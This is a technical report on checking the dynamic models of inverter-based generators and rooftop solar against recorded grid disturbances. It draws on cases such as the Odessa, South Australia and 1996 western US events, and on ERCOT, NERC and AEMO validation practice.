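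The strength of this check depends on the evidence. ERCOT accepts screenshots or photographs of the actual settings, but also attestations from the manufacturer. Rose (2026), in *MOD-026-2 and ERCOT model review process*, advises owners not to rely on manufacturers to know the settings in the field, especially after someone has tuned them. A screenshot taken after the last change is clearly better evidence than a manufacturer's attestation.

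### Plant M

Plant M was one of the solar plants that cut output near Odessa on June 4, 2022. It lost 146 MW, for a mixture of reasons. Its model had passed the quality tests, although every inverter on the site had the wrong configuration, according to NERC's December 2022 report. (Nobody had tested the affected plants' EMT models for quality, so it was presumably the positive-sequence model that passed.)

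The tests could not have revealed the mistake because they are run on the model file. If the file describes a correctly configured plant, it passes, whatever settings the technicians have entered in the inverters. More tests would not have helped either. The latest requirements from the consultancy Electranix include about 50 performance tests, according to ESIG's *EMT Model Testing Intake* (2025), but all of them would have run on the same file.

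Unit model validation would also have missed the error, since the inverter tested in the laboratory was not one of Plant M's. Someone had to read the settings on site and compare them with the model. This should have been easy at Plant M, because every inverter was misconfigured and checking any one of them could have exposed the error. A plant with only a few misconfigured inverters needs a much more thorough inspection.

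### The reward for a model that looks good

In *IBR Modeling Update*, a presentation he gave as NERC's director of engineering and security integration, Quint (2022) called confusing model quality with plant performance a major problem. By model quality he meant mainly accuracy, but people in the industry had told NERC that "model quality tests are not supposed to check model accuracy". If planners approve a model because the simulated plant performs well, developers, owners and manufacturers benefit from submitting a model that performs well, whether or not it resembles the equipment.

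In one of Quint's five anonymized examples, a site had voltage trips. The manufacturer had reproduced the problem in simulation, fixed it, and supplied site-specific models in both EMT and positive-sequence form. The developer submitted a standard library model anyway, because it was easier to get approved and "we need to start producing MWs to make money". Another developer knowingly submitted a good-looking generic model instead of the manufacturer's.

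The other examples look less like deception. One company guessed at library parameters because the planner's template for verification reports used library models as its examples. Another wrongly believed that user-defined models were not allowed. At a complex site with equipment from several manufacturers, the developer submitted library models without checking how the controllers worked together, and the models easily met the planner's requirements. Quint did not estimate how common any of this was. A clearer template would solve some of these cases, but only checking the equipment will stop a developer who knowingly submits the wrong model.

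Library models suit this purpose because they respond smoothly. A speaker at an ESIG meeting in June 2025 warned that they may give "the illusion of compliance". EMT models can mislead in the same way. Kamel shows two revisions of an EMT model of the same plant controller. Only the later revision included a parameter for how often the controller sends commands to the inverters. In another of her examples, the simulated inverters regulated voltage themselves, while the inverters on site followed reactive power commands from the plant controller.

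Tuning a model to pass is not dishonest in itself, and it can be hard to do. Many inverters set their reactive current during a dip to

I_q = I_q0 + K ΔV

where I_q0 is the reactive current before the fault, ΔV is the depth of the dip and K is an adjustable gain. ERCOT tests ride-through with the plant supplying reactive power beforehand and again with the plant absorbing it. Suppose the voltage falls to 80% and the inverter had been absorbing 0.31 of its rated current. Raising K from 3 to 4 increases the current it injects from 0.29 to 0.49, which supports the voltage better. But if it had been supplying 0.31, a K of 4 calls for 1.11. That uses up a current limit of 1.1 and leaves nothing for the active current that ERCOT also requires. The engineer has to find settings that work in both cases, and the model is accurate only if technicians then put those settings in the inverters.

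### When two models agree

ERCOT requires a plant's EMT and positive-sequence models to match closely. A mismatch means at least one is wrong. Quint described a new wind plant whose output fell to zero after a fault cleared and then recovered slowly. The EMT study had shown a similar recovery, but the positive-sequence study had shown power returning almost at once.

Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both models usually depend on the same information about the plant. If an engineer enters an overvoltage trip of 1.3 in both models and the installed inverters trip at 1.2, the two curves can match perfectly while both models fail to predict the trip.

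An engineer can also make the two models match better without learning anything about the plant. In their October 2026 benchmark of a 200 MW plant, Cheerla and colleagues varied one gain in the voltage control of the library's plant-control block. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 changed nothing, because the simulated inverters were already at their reactive power limits. Raising it to 0.15 narrowed the gap in reactive power between the two models from 19.6 to 10.6 megavars when the voltage fell by 3%, and from 30.2 to 12.2 megavars when it rose by 3%. In the low-voltage ride-through test, the gap stayed at 18.5 megavars.

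Cheerla and colleagues were diagnosing the mismatch and did not recommend 0.15 as the correct value. If the EMT model is wrong, tuning the library model to match it only copies the error.

### What screening removes

The tests are still worth running because a planner assembling a model of the whole grid needs every plant model to start cleanly and respond in the right direction. A single model that trips after a 3% voltage step can spoil a study of hundreds of plants. Rose concluded in 2023 that simply asking for models is not enough.

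Repeating the tests as the project advances also exposes assumptions that were too optimistic. *Accurate Dynamic Models and Submission Requirements in the Interconnection Process* (Rezvani, 2025) reports that ERCOT had received models whose plant controllers had very high gains and no communication delay. In such cases, the developer chose the controller's manufacturer later and sent a realistic model only during commissioning. Since May 2024, a plant cannot begin commercial operation until ERCOT has compared its as-built model with the one ERCOT studied earlier (Kang, 2025, *PGRR109 Model Review Process and Timeline*).

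Rezvani also described technicians who changed the reactive power limits in the field. Once the owner had put the new limits in the plant's model, the model tripped in the ride-through test or could no longer deliver full active power. The tests would have missed this problem with the plant itself if the owner had not updated the model.

ERCOT can reject a model at its own discretion, and under its Planning Guide the owner then has 30 days to correct it, according to ERCOT (2026). Rose's 2026 presentation lists the five most common reasons for rejection but gives no rejection or correction rates. Four of them concern incomplete or badly organized submissions:

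- The owner left out the required ride-through curves.
- The model groups the plant's units differently from its registration.
- Files for one of the required software versions are missing.
- The standard template is missing.

The remaining reason is that the plant's models in different programs don't match. Missing files and curves do harm a study, and ERCOT staff said in spring 2026 that poor ride-through submissions were the main cause of delays. But none of the five reasons is a difference between the model and the plant. ERCOT did check whether models matched plants' actual responses to disturbances, but in 2023 Rose described that check as ad hoc.

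## How is a plant model checked against a recorded disturbance?

A recording of a real disturbance shows what the installed plant did, with whatever settings and firmware it had that day. Matching the recording is therefore a harder test for a model than a set of simulated disturbances. Engineers in the western United States adopted this test in the 1990s, when nearly all generators on their grid were spinning machines.

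### The western outage of August 1996

On August 10, 1996, a 500 kV line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and flashed over. Five minutes later, thirteen generating units at the McNary hydro plant began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power started to swing between distant parts of the grid about once every four seconds, and the swings grew. The lines between Oregon and California opened 75 seconds after the first McNary trip. The western grid broke into four islands and lost 30,390 MW of load, which affected 7.49 million customers.

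In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the same sequence of events with the region's official database of dynamic models, which individual utilities had supplied. In the simulation, the swings died away and the grid stayed stable. The voltage did not decay as it had in the field, and the frequency dip after the McNary trips was only 60% as deep as recorded.

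The investigators found several reasons why the simulation did not match the recording. In the database, the high-voltage dc line to southern California held its power constant, while the power on the real line had swung with the rest of the grid. The simulated large steam turbines raised their output as soon as the frequency fell, although real ones may take minutes. The simulation also left out the automatic controls that restore frequency, and the voltage controls at hydro plants on the lower Columbia River. Even with all this corrected, the simulated grid damped the swings more than the real one had. So they also replaced the simple formula for loads with a mix of motors and other loads, to represent air conditioning and irrigation on a Saturday in August.

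The revised simulation followed the recordings closely. Just before the break-up, the real swings had a damping of −7.62% (negative damping means that swings grow) and the simulated ones −6.35%. But Kosterev and colleagues tested the revised models on the same event they had used to revise them. Most of the corrections came from known facts about the equipment, so they should hold on other days too. The new load models are less certain, because the team changed them in response to the remaining mismatch between the curves. In slides published by NASPI (2013), a North American group that promotes synchronized grid measurements, Kosterev wrote that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events, but that such models predict future ones "only in principle, and not in detail".

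After the outage, western power plants had to undergo baseline performance tests and update the results every five years, according to the CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission grid, began its own monitoring in 1999. Tests five years apart can still miss many changes. In *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, Allen and Kosterev (2013) warned that small discrepancies add up, so models "drift" away from the real grid unless engineers keep comparing the two. An inverter-based plant can diverge from its model overnight if a technician installs new firmware.

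### Playback, step by step

To reproduce a whole blackout, engineers first have to reconstruct the state of the entire grid just before it. Playback, which ERCOT used on six plants after the 2022 Odessa event, avoids this by testing one plant at a time:

1. The engineer takes a recording from the point of interconnection that includes voltage, frequency, active power and reactive power.
2. The engineer sets the model to the plant's condition just before the disturbance, including its output, its control mode and the number of inverters in service.
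3. A simulated source replaces the grid and reproduces the recorded voltage and frequency, moment by moment.
4. The model responds, and the program calculates the plant's active and reactive power.
5. The engineer compares these with the recorded values.

To check an EMT model, the engineer imposes the recorded waveforms of the three phase voltages and compares the model's currents with the recorded ones, as Mahapatra, Mitra and Kundu explain in *Data-driven Modeling for Grid Edge IBRs* (2024). For grid-forming inverters, which maintain their own voltage, they instead impose active and reactive power and compare voltage and frequency.

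The drawback of playback is that the imposed voltage does not react to the model. If a model injects 20 megavars too many, the voltage on a real grid would rise and the plant's controls would respond, but in playback the voltage still follows the recording. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of models of large computing loads, cites a load model that matched the recorded power in playback but responded differently when its makers put it back into a simulated network. Playback is therefore good at exposing a wrong plant model, but a model that passes can still respond incorrectly in a grid study.

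### Measuring the error

Engineers often judge the match by eye, which is quick but hard to repeat consistently. The usual measures start from the error at each sample n:

e(n) = P_sim(n) − P_meas(n)

Over N samples, the most common summaries are

mean error = (1/N) Σ e(n)

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |e(n)|

root-mean-square error = √[(1/N) Σ e(n)²]

maximum error = the largest |e(n)|

The mean error shows whether the model's output is too high or too low overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A model whose output is 10 MW too high for five seconds and 10 MW too low for the next five has a mean error of zero.

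A small average error can also hide a missed trip. For example, a 100 MW plant might have 100 inverters of 1 MW each and be recorded for 20 seconds, with a short fault in the middle. When the breakers clear the fault, 14 inverters trip and stay off, so the plant produces 100 MW for the first ten seconds and 86 MW for the last ten. No inverters trip in the model, so its error, leaving aside the fault itself, is zero for the first half of the recording and 14 MW for the second. The mean absolute error is 7 MW, or 7% of the plant's rating, and the root-mean-square error is 9.9 MW. The same model would have a mean absolute error of only 3.5 MW if the recording had started 20 seconds earlier.

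The IEC standard for validating wind turbine and wind plant models, *Wind energy generation systems* (61400-27-2, 2020), reduces this problem by calculating errors separately for set time windows. In the example, the mean absolute error in the window after the fault is the full 14 MW. The standard defines how to measure accuracy but, by design, sets no limit on the error, so grid operators decide how much accuracy they need.

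### How close is close enough?

Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, has set limits based on the IEC measures. Its *Requirements for Generators (RfG)* (2020) allows a maximum error of 17% of rated power after a fault, a mean error of 15% and a mean absolute error of 17%. The third limit is redundant because the mean absolute error can never exceed the maximum error. The model of the example plant, with an error of 14% after the fault, would meet all three limits even though it did not reproduce the trip of 14 inverters.

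Energinet bases these limits on standard fault tests, which manufacturers typically carry out on single units. If a single turbine tripped and its model did not, the error would be 100% and the model would fail. The limits are too loose only for a whole plant that loses a few of its units.

The same error would also exceed Australia's limits. AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) require the difference between the plant's final output and the model's prediction to be no more than 2% of the plant's capacity or 10% of the total change in output, whichever is smaller. For a 100 MW plant, the limit is at most 2 MW, and the example model's error is seven times that. While the output is still changing, the difference must be within 10% of the total change for 95% of the samples.

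Both operators judge EMT models on filtered or averaged quantities, not on the raw waveform. This makes sense for measuring power, but a model can meet the limits without reproducing the millisecond spikes that tripped inverters at Odessa. Such an error would show up only as lost output afterward, and only if the spike in that event was high enough to cause a trip.

The new US standard, MOD-026-2, sets no numerical limit on how far a model's response may differ from the measured one. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that the owner must document a comparison with a staged test or a real disturbance, and that the transmission planner decides whether the match is acceptable.

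A model's accuracy can also depend on which quantity the engineer compares. *Frequency Response Study on the ERCOT under High Photovoltaic (PV) Penetration Conditions* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2020) compared an adjusted model of the whole Texas grid with recordings of five generator trips. For a 390 MW trip in January 2016, the simulated frequency reached its lowest point at 59.903 Hz, against 59.902 Hz in the recording. But the simulated frequency fell at 30 millihertz per second, while the real frequency fell at 23. An engineer could use this model to study whether the frequency would reach the level for disconnecting customers, but would have to allow for an error of 30% when studying how quickly reserves must respond.

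### What each recorder can see

A plant model can't be checked against a recording that missed the event, whatever error measure is used. Four kinds of record are useful, and some are much more detailed than others.

| Record | Typical resolution | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room data | One value every 1 to 4 seconds | Lost output and slow recovery | Most of what happens during the fault |
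| Phasor measurement unit | 30 or 60 values a second | Size and angle of voltage and current, frequency, power | Anything much shorter than a cycle |
| Waveform recorder or relay | Many samples per cycle | Spikes, phase jumps and unbalance | Usually anything outside a short period around the fault |
| Inverter log | Event codes, ideally timed to the millisecond | Which protection function tripped the inverter | The voltage and current that caused the trip |

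A phasor measurement unit uses a precise shared clock, so engineers can line up its data with recordings from distant places. But even at 60 values a second, it reports only once per cycle, which is too slow to capture the spikes that tripped inverters at Odessa. Engineers need a recording of the waveform to test protection that responds to such spikes.

Few plants record the waveform where the protection measures it. In the 2021 Odessa event, inverters that lost 269 MW logged ac overvoltage codes. According to TRC's *NERC Issues Odessa Texas Disturbance Report*, a summary by an engineering consultancy, waveform recordings are generally made at the grid connection, not at individual inverters. Investigators could therefore read the logged cause of the trip but could not check it against the voltage at the inverters' terminals. ERCOT (2022) found that control-room data alone was often insufficient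 to identify the problem in 2021, while data from fault recorders, phasor measurement units and relays was very helpful.

A year later, only seven of the fourteen affected solar plants provided the phasor data that ERCOT required (ERCOT, 2022). Most provided some high-resolution relay data, but engineers took a long time to find the files that had correct timestamps and included both voltage and current. The 2022 fault lasted only 50 milliseconds, so if a plant's clock is off by a tenth of a second, its output seems to fall before the fault begins or after it ends.

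An inverter's fault codes from a disturbance are easily lost because its memory is limited. New codes can overwrite them if nobody downloads them soon enough, and the plant may produce many new codes as it restarts. Without the codes, an engineer can see how much output a plant lost but has to guess why. ERCOT listed 59 MW of lost output at two plants in 2022 under unknown or miscellaneous causes. After similar events in California in 2021, pv magazine (2022) reported, investigators could not prove why some plants had recovered slowly because data were missing. NERC's new standard on recording disturbances, *PRC-028-1*, covers fault codes and alarms, but older inverters have to record them only if they can.

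### Why a good match can mislead

Most recorded disturbances are too mild to activate an inverter's protection. Suppose an inverter trips when the voltage falls below 80% of its rated value, but the recorded dip reached only 92%. A model with the wrong trip setting, or with no protection at all, can match that recording as well as a correct one.

How accurate a model appears can depend on the type of disturbance used to test it. In a comparison published by ESIG, engineers fitted a generic wind model to the manufacturer's own model of a Vestas turbine. The two responded alike when the frequency rose or fell, but the generic model matched poorly in a fault, so testing it only on frequency events would have missed the problem. The comparison used no field data.

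A severe event tests more of the model but may not determine its settings. Suppose the voltage drops abruptly to 60% for 0.2 seconds and an inverter trips after 0.1 seconds. A model set to trip below 70% after 0.1 seconds reproduces this, and so does one set to trip below 85% after the same delay. If a later fault lowers the voltage to 80% for 0.2 seconds, only the second model trips. We cannot tell from the first recording alone which model is right. Mahapatra and colleagues note that a generic model calibrated on a single event often fails to represent an inverter's response to others.

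### Freezing the model before the test

A plant model is best tested on a recorded disturbance that nobody used to tune it. In their November 2026 review, Cheerla and Yogarathnam turned this idea into a protocol for models of data centers, whose power supplies, like inverters, follow protection settings and firmware that planners rarely see. In the protocol, engineers freeze a model by recording its structure, parameters and settings before the comparison and changing nothing afterward. An event is held out if nobody used it to set any part of the model. The review classifies fitting a model to an event as calibration, however close the match.

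Under the protocol, engineers first state what decision the model will support and which quantity matters for it. They work out which parameters the available recordings can determine, tune the model, and freeze it along with the firmware version and protection settings. They then compare it with a held-out event of the relevant kind, using an error limit set in advance. They repeat the test after any material change to the equipment.

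Cheerla and Yogarathnam demonstrated the protocol on an invented facility, so they knew the right answers. When the voltage fell below 0.70 of its rated value, 40% of the facility's load disconnected. Another 35% disconnected below 0.60, and the rest stayed connected. They tuned a model to two voltage dips, then tested it without further changes on three others, allowing a root-mean-square error in power of at most 5%.

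| Voltage during the dip | Use | Error | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 for 0.15 seconds | Tuning | 1.0% | – |
| 0.55 for 0.30 seconds | Tuning | 1.1% | – |
| 0.50 for 0.25 seconds | Held out | 1.1% | Yes |
| 0.58 for 0.25 seconds | Held out | 13.9% | No |
| 0.55 twice, 1.5 seconds apart | Held out | 59.1% | No |

The model failed on the dip to 0.58 because its lower threshold was wrong. The tuning dips had gone to 0.65 and 0.55, so the threshold could be almost anywhere between those values, and the fitting procedure had put it at 0.55. The model therefore kept 35% of the load connected when it should have disconnected. It failed on the double dip because the facility stayed on its batteries after the second dip, and the model had no function for keeping track of the first. Neither error was visible in the tuning events, which the model fit very well.

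Tests on real recordings are scarce. In one study that the review describes, a standard load model with default parameters missed the current recorded at data centers by 112% in a deep voltage dip and 22% in a shallow one. A machine-learning method then fitted the model to each event separately, using 2,806 sampled parameter sets, and reduced the errors to 9% and 6.6%. Nobody tested either fitted model on another event. Among the 160 documents in the main review, Cheerla and Yogarathnam found no data-center model that had passed a test against a measured disturbance not used to fit it.

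They acknowledge that their rule goes beyond current practice for generators too. MOD-026-2 does not prohibit owners from tuning a model on the same event they compare it with. An owner can therefore adjust a plant model until it matches a recording, submit that match as validation, and comply with the standard.

NERC's *June 2022 Odessa Disturbance* describes the second Odessa event as nearly identical to the first, which happened at the same location just over a year earlier, so an engineer could have tuned a plant's model on the 2021 recording and tested it on the 2022 one. After the 2021 event, however, the manufacturer began disabling the loss-of-synchronism trip, so a model that correctly included the trip in 2021 might be wrong about the same plant a year later. If the model fails the test, the engineer has to check whether the equipment changed between the two events before blaming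 the original model.

Severe disturbances are rare at any one plant, so an owner with a single good recording may object to saving it for a test and having nothing left for tuning. Saving it is probably still better if the inverter settings are available, because the owner can take trip thresholds and delays directly from the inverters. A new plant has no recordings, so the planner has to decide whether to let it connect before anyone can run this test.

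## How well do aggregate models predict the disconnection of rooftop solar?

Engineers can test the model of a large plant against a recording from its point of interconnection. They can't do this for rooftop solar, because no operator records each rooftop system at high speed. Rooftop systems can still determine the outcome of a fault. Just before a fault in South Australia on March 25, 2024, rooftop systems and other small solar plants were supplying 79% of the electricity in use.

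A planner's simulation usually extends only to the substations that feed local networks. Each substation may have thousands of inverters downstream, made by many manufacturers, installed under different rules and exposed to different voltages along the street. Nobody has the data to model them individually, so the planner puts one aggregate model at each substation to calculate what fraction of the solar output disconnects.

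The usual aggregate model is DER_A, named after distributed energy resources, the small generators and batteries on local networks. In *Proposal for DER_A Model*, Pourbeik (2016) derived it from the standard library model of a large solar plant, reducing the number of parameters from 121 to 48. EPRI recommends it for modeling rooftop-scale generation in planning studies.

### One voltage dip, step by step

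Five parameters determine how much solar output DER_A loses when the voltage falls. The values below are for inverters installed under Australia's 2015 standard. They come from AEMO's *PSS®E models for load and distributed PV in the NEM* (2022), which describes an Australian version of DER_A.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vl1 | Voltage at which the first inverters stop | 0.9 |
| vl0 | Voltage at which all of them have stopped | About 0.51 |
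| tvl1 | Time below vl1 after which some stopped inverters stay off | 0.037 s |
| tvl0 | Time below vl0 after which all of them stay off | 1.77 s |
| Vrfrac | Fraction of the stopped inverters that come back | 0.713 |

(The value of vl0 is calculated from AEMO's result that 78% of these inverters remain connected after a dip to 0.6.)

Between vl1 and vl0 the number of stopped inverters rises in a straight line. If the lowest voltage is V_min and the dip outlasts tvl1 but not tvl0, the share still connected afterward is

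share = 1 − (1 − Vrfrac) × (vl1 − V_min) / (vl1 − vl0)

Suppose 100 MW of rooftop solar sits behind a substation, and a fault lowers the voltage to 0.7 for 0.1 seconds. That is 0.2 below vl1, or 51% of the way to vl0, so the model stops 51 MW of inverters. Because the dip lasts longer than 0.037 seconds, only 71.3% of the stopped inverters return when the voltage recovers, and about 15 MW stays off. If the breakers had cleared the fault in 0.03 seconds, all of them would have returned.

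A voltage dip to 0.6 per unit causes a loss of 22 MW of rooftop solar generation. If all the inverters dated from before October 2016, when an older standard applied, the loss would be 38 MW.

The straight line describes a group of inverters rather than any single one. Pourbeik intended it to represent the change in voltage along a feeder, which exposes some inverters to a deeper dip than others. AEMO also uses it to represent differences between inverter products. Both vary from place to place, so EPRI warns that the right values depend on the region and may differ a lot from the defaults.

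DER_A handles frequency more crudely. The whole model trips if the frequency stays below a single threshold for long enough. Real inverters in Australia trip at many different frequencies, so AEMO added 13 steps for low frequency, 13 for high frequency, and three for how fast the frequency changes. AEMO's version has 134 parameters, more than the large-plant model that DER_A was meant to simplify.

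### How to measure a loss that nobody meters

Solar Analytics, an Australian monitoring company, records data from thousands of individual rooftop systems, typically about once a minute. After a disturbance, AEMO's engineers count how many systems dropped out in the next reading and scale the result up to the whole region, allowing for each inverter's size, standard and, where the sample is large enough, manufacturer. UNSW's *Project MATCH Knowledge Sharing Report 2* (2024), from a project with AEMO and Solar Analytics, covers using linear models to do this scaling and estimate its error.

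Minute-by-minute data can show that an inverter stopped, but not whether low or high voltage tripped it. They also miss stops that last less than a second.

Another clue is the change in net demand, which is what customers use minus what small solar plants produce. It goes up when solar disconnects and down when the fault switches off air conditioners, motors and other equipment:

change in net demand = solar lost − load lost

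Operators can calculate net demand every few seconds from the output of large generators and the flows between regions. But the measurements are not synchronized, so the total is unreliable for periods shorter than about 30 seconds. The total also doesn't separate the loss of solar from the loss of load. AEMO's engineers estimate the solar loss from the monitored rooftops and calculate the load loss from the equation, so any error in the solar estimate carries over to the load estimate.

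In laboratory tests, UNSW, a university in Sydney, applied 0.12-second voltage dips to individual inverters. The makes and models tested accounted for about 19% of Australia's installed capacity when AEMO first set the parameters. Of the 20 inverters tested under the 2015 standard, three disconnected when the voltage fell to 90% of normal, and nine when it fell to 20%. One disconnected at 40%, stayed connected at 30% and disconnected again at 20%. A straight line relating voltage to disconnections cannot reproduce that pattern.

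Settings based on these tests predicted too little disconnection in real events. AEMO therefore raised vl0 until the model came closer to the field data, and suggested that the tested inverters might not have been representative. Another possible reason is that some rooftop inverters trip when the voltage's phase angle jumps, as UNSW also found in the laboratory, and AEMO's positive-sequence model does not include those trips. If the higher vl0 partly compensates for them, the model will be less accurate in faults where the phase jump is unusually large or small for the depth of the dip.

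### Measured and simulated losses in 2024

AEMO's *Validation of dynamic models for distributed PV and composite load* (2025) provides the best test of AEMO's model by comparing simulations with three disturbances in early 2024. The measured losses are estimates scaled up from the Solar Analytics sample, with uncertainty in brackets.

| Event | Small-scale solar output before | Measured loss | Simulated loss |
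|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, February 13 | 2,502 MW | 424 MW (347–508) | 419 MW |
| South Australia, March 25 | 1,478 MW | 222 MW (192–266) | 223 MW |
| South Australia, March 27 | 1,298 MW | 143 MW (117–156) | 175 MW |

The measured losses were 17%, 15% and 11% of solar output, and the simulated losses were 17%, 15% and 13%. The third simulated loss is 22% too high and falls outside the measured range, but this is still a good result for a model of so many unknown devices. The older method, which treated rooftop solar as negative demand, predicted no disconnection.

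The 2024 events were also a fairer test than the disturbances from 2017 to 2021 that AEMO's engineers had used to tune the model's trip settings. Even on those earlier events, the error in predicted solar loss during voltage disturbances ranged from −25% to +33%. A later revision, described in AEMO's *PSS®E composite load and distributed PV model updates* (2023), did not recalibrate the trip settings. The 2024 events were still not entirely independent tests, because the engineers adjusted the simulated faults to match recorded voltages.

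The near-perfect match in Victoria was partly luck. Four faults hit the grid within about five seconds, but the model can calculate disconnections only for the first fault that crosses its thresholds. The engineers therefore simulated only the third fault, which they already knew was the deepest, and compared the result with the loss from all four. AEMO advises users to allow an uncertainty of ±30%, which seems more realistic than the 1% error in Victoria.

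The model did much worse on load, and therefore on net demand. In Victoria it predicted that 909 MW of load would switch off, but an estimated 1,294 MW did. In South Australia it predicted roughly twice as much load loss as occurred.

The solar prediction for March 25 was almost exact, but the simulation showed net demand rising by only 23 MW, when it actually rose by 118 MW. The rest of the grid has to cover the net change, so a planner relying on the simulation would have underestimated the shortfall by 95 MW.

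Errors can also cancel. At Ringwood, a substation in Melbourne, the old method matched the recorded net demand after the February fault quite well because it left out both the solar loss and the load loss, which happened to be similar in size. When the engineers added the solar model but kept the old load model, the match got worse.

The new models also reproduced a brief jump in net demand that the old method misses. The jump occurs because customers' equipment recovers from a fault slightly faster than rooftop solar does. On one Adelaide feeder, it raised net demand by 4.5 MW, from 0.78 MW. In a simulation of South Australia with a more severe fault and very high solar output, the jump exceeded 1,000 MW for up to 200 milliseconds. The feeder recordings make such a jump plausible, but nobody has high-speed measurements of a whole region that could confirm its size.

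### Standards, and what is actually on the roof

An inverter's installation date helps predict how it will behave, because the standards changed. In the United States, IEEE 1547 has moved away from quick disconnection and now requires new inverters to ride through many voltage dips. In Pourbeik's example of how DER_A can represent both older and newer inverters, the older ones might disconnect after 0.1 seconds below 90% voltage, and the newer ones only after a second below 50%. NERC's *Reliability Guideline* on DER_A also covers both.

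Australia's equivalent is AS/NZS 4777.2. Its 2020 edition, which has stronger ride-through requirements, became mandatory for new installations in December 2021, according to AEMO's *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (2023). But because of their findings on compliance, AEMO's engineers model inverters as following the 2020 edition only if they were installed from April 2023 onward.

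The new edition of the standard made a clear difference in the March 2024 faults, but only for smaller inverters. Those below 30 kW installed after April 2023 hardly disconnected. Those between 30 and 100 kW, a size more typical of businesses than homes, lost about 40% of their output regardless of installation date. A model that assumed every new inverter followed the new standard would have been accurate for homes but would have underestimated the lost output from larger systems.

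Inverters in the field have often failed to perform other required functions. The 2015 edition of the standard required them to reduce output when frequency is too high, but AEMO found that only 30% to 50% did so correctly and a similar share did not respond. Its engineers therefore multiplied the standard's gain of 28.6 by 35% and used 10 in the model. They also switched off the model's voltage-support function, partly because field measurements suggested that 70% to 80% of inverters did not provide it as specified.

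These corrections are sensible, but they average correct and incorrect installations. If installers or manufacturers fix the settings, the model will be wrong until someone updates it. On-site inspections cover only 1% to 2% of installations, so the change may be slow to appear in the records. In a submission to an Australian government consultation, AEMO wrote that its compliance investigations "reveal persistent gaps" and suggested checking devices throughout their lives, not only at initial certification. A further amendment to the standard, meant to improve performance and compliance, became mandatory on August 23, 2025, according to Energy Networks Australia's *FAQ Changes to Inverter Standards AS/NZS 4777.2*.

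### Great Britain, August 9, 2019

In Great Britain, small generators made a major disturbance worse by disconnecting for reasons that the voltage part of DER_A does not cover. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and a large offshore wind farm and a gas-fired plant lost output almost at once. National Grid ESO, then the British grid operator, estimated in its September 2019 technical report that about 150 MW of distributed generation disconnected because of a jump in phase angle, and about 350 MW more because the frequency was falling too fast. After further losses at the gas plant, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers.

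The 500 MW included other small generators as well as solar, and it was an estimate because the operator did not meter them. Both groups tripped on anti-islanding protection, as three solar sites did at Odessa in 2022.

DER_A as Pourbeik specified it responds to neither signal. AEMO's version includes trips on the rate of change of frequency, but the lowest threshold is 0.4 Hz per second, taken from Australian laboratory tests. Many British generators tripped at 0.125 Hz per second, so a planner who used the Australian settings in Britain could have missed this loss too.

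### A regional fraction, but not a particular street

The 2024 comparisons support using an aggregate model to estimate what share of a region's rooftop solar a fault will disconnect, with a margin of about 30%. They give much less support to its predictions for a particular feeder. AEMO uses one set of parameters for each region, so two substations with the same dip lose the same fraction of their solar output in the model, even if one serves a suburb where most inverters are a brand that trips easily. The location data are also incomplete, so the engineers could match only about 86% of installed capacity to a point in the simulated grid and spread the rest in proportion.

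A regional average can be accurate even when the local errors are large, because those errors partly cancel. Such an average is good enough to calculate how much reserve a region needs, but not to predict whether one substation will overload.

The model also represents a new product as if it behaved like the older inverters in its group, until someone tests the product or enough units go through a recorded fault. This problem is most pressing for home batteries. AEMO had not calibrated its model for them by June 2025, although it cites a forecast of 5.6 GW in Australia by 2036–37.

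## Has Australia's stricter model regime worked better?

AEMO can require a detailed model of every large plant, though it can only estimate how rooftop solar will behave. Australia's rules on these models are stricter than North America's, and several were introduced after a 2016 blackout whose cause was missing from all the models. AEMO's simulations have since revealed a dangerous interaction among five solar farms and helped engineers fix it. However, they did not predict a second oscillation, which appeared in the same area four months after the fix.

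### South Australia, September 28, 2016

Shortly after 4:16 p.m., during a storm with tornadoes, five faults within a minute and a half caused six voltage dips on the South Australian grid. Before the faults, wind farms were supplying 883 MW of the state's 1,826 MW of demand, gas plants were supplying 330 MW, and two links from neighboring Victoria were supplying the other 613 MW.

Each fault was ordinary. The breakers cleared them all in 80 to 120 milliseconds, and the turbines could ride through any one of the voltage dips. But software on most of the turbines also counted the dips. If a turbine had to ride through more than a set number within two minutes, the software disconnected it, stopped it or cut its output. The figures below come from AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017).

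| Wind farms | Ride-throughs allowed in two minutes | Ride-throughs that day | Output at 4:18:08 p.m. (MW) | Output seven seconds later (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | 226 | 28 |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | 191 | −3 |
| Mt Millar | No counter | 5 | 67 | 2 |
| Five farms that stayed on | 10 (one unconfirmed) | 0 to 6 | 393 | 351 |

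The first nine farms lost 456 MW in under seven seconds. About 40 MW of this came from high winds and other turbine protection. Mt Millar's turbines stop their current during a dip and then recover slowly. Imports from Victoria surged to replace the lost power, and about 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, protection opened the main link, removing another 900 MW. The frequency of the 50 Hz grid fell below 47 Hz, too fast for the relays that disconnect customers in an emergency, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

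AEMO later simulated the same faults without the wind farms' cuts in output. In the simulation, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria, even when the engineers assumed that high winds had removed another 200 MW of generation.

The counters protected the turbines from mechanical stress and allowed time for cooling in the resistors that absorb energy during a dip. But AEMO did not know about them, and no turbine model it had received included one. A more detailed type of simulation would not have helped, because a positive-sequence program could easily run a counter, which takes only a few lines of code.

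AEMO's connection studies typically applied the faults with the lowest voltage and the longest clearing time, not a series of milder ones. To validate ride-through, owners compared their models with recordings of natural faults, because causing a fault on purpose puts the grid and the plant at risk. Nobody had reported a problem with repeated dips. A wind farm's model could therefore have matched every recording made before September 28 and still have wrongly predicted the farm's response to the repeated dips that afternoon.

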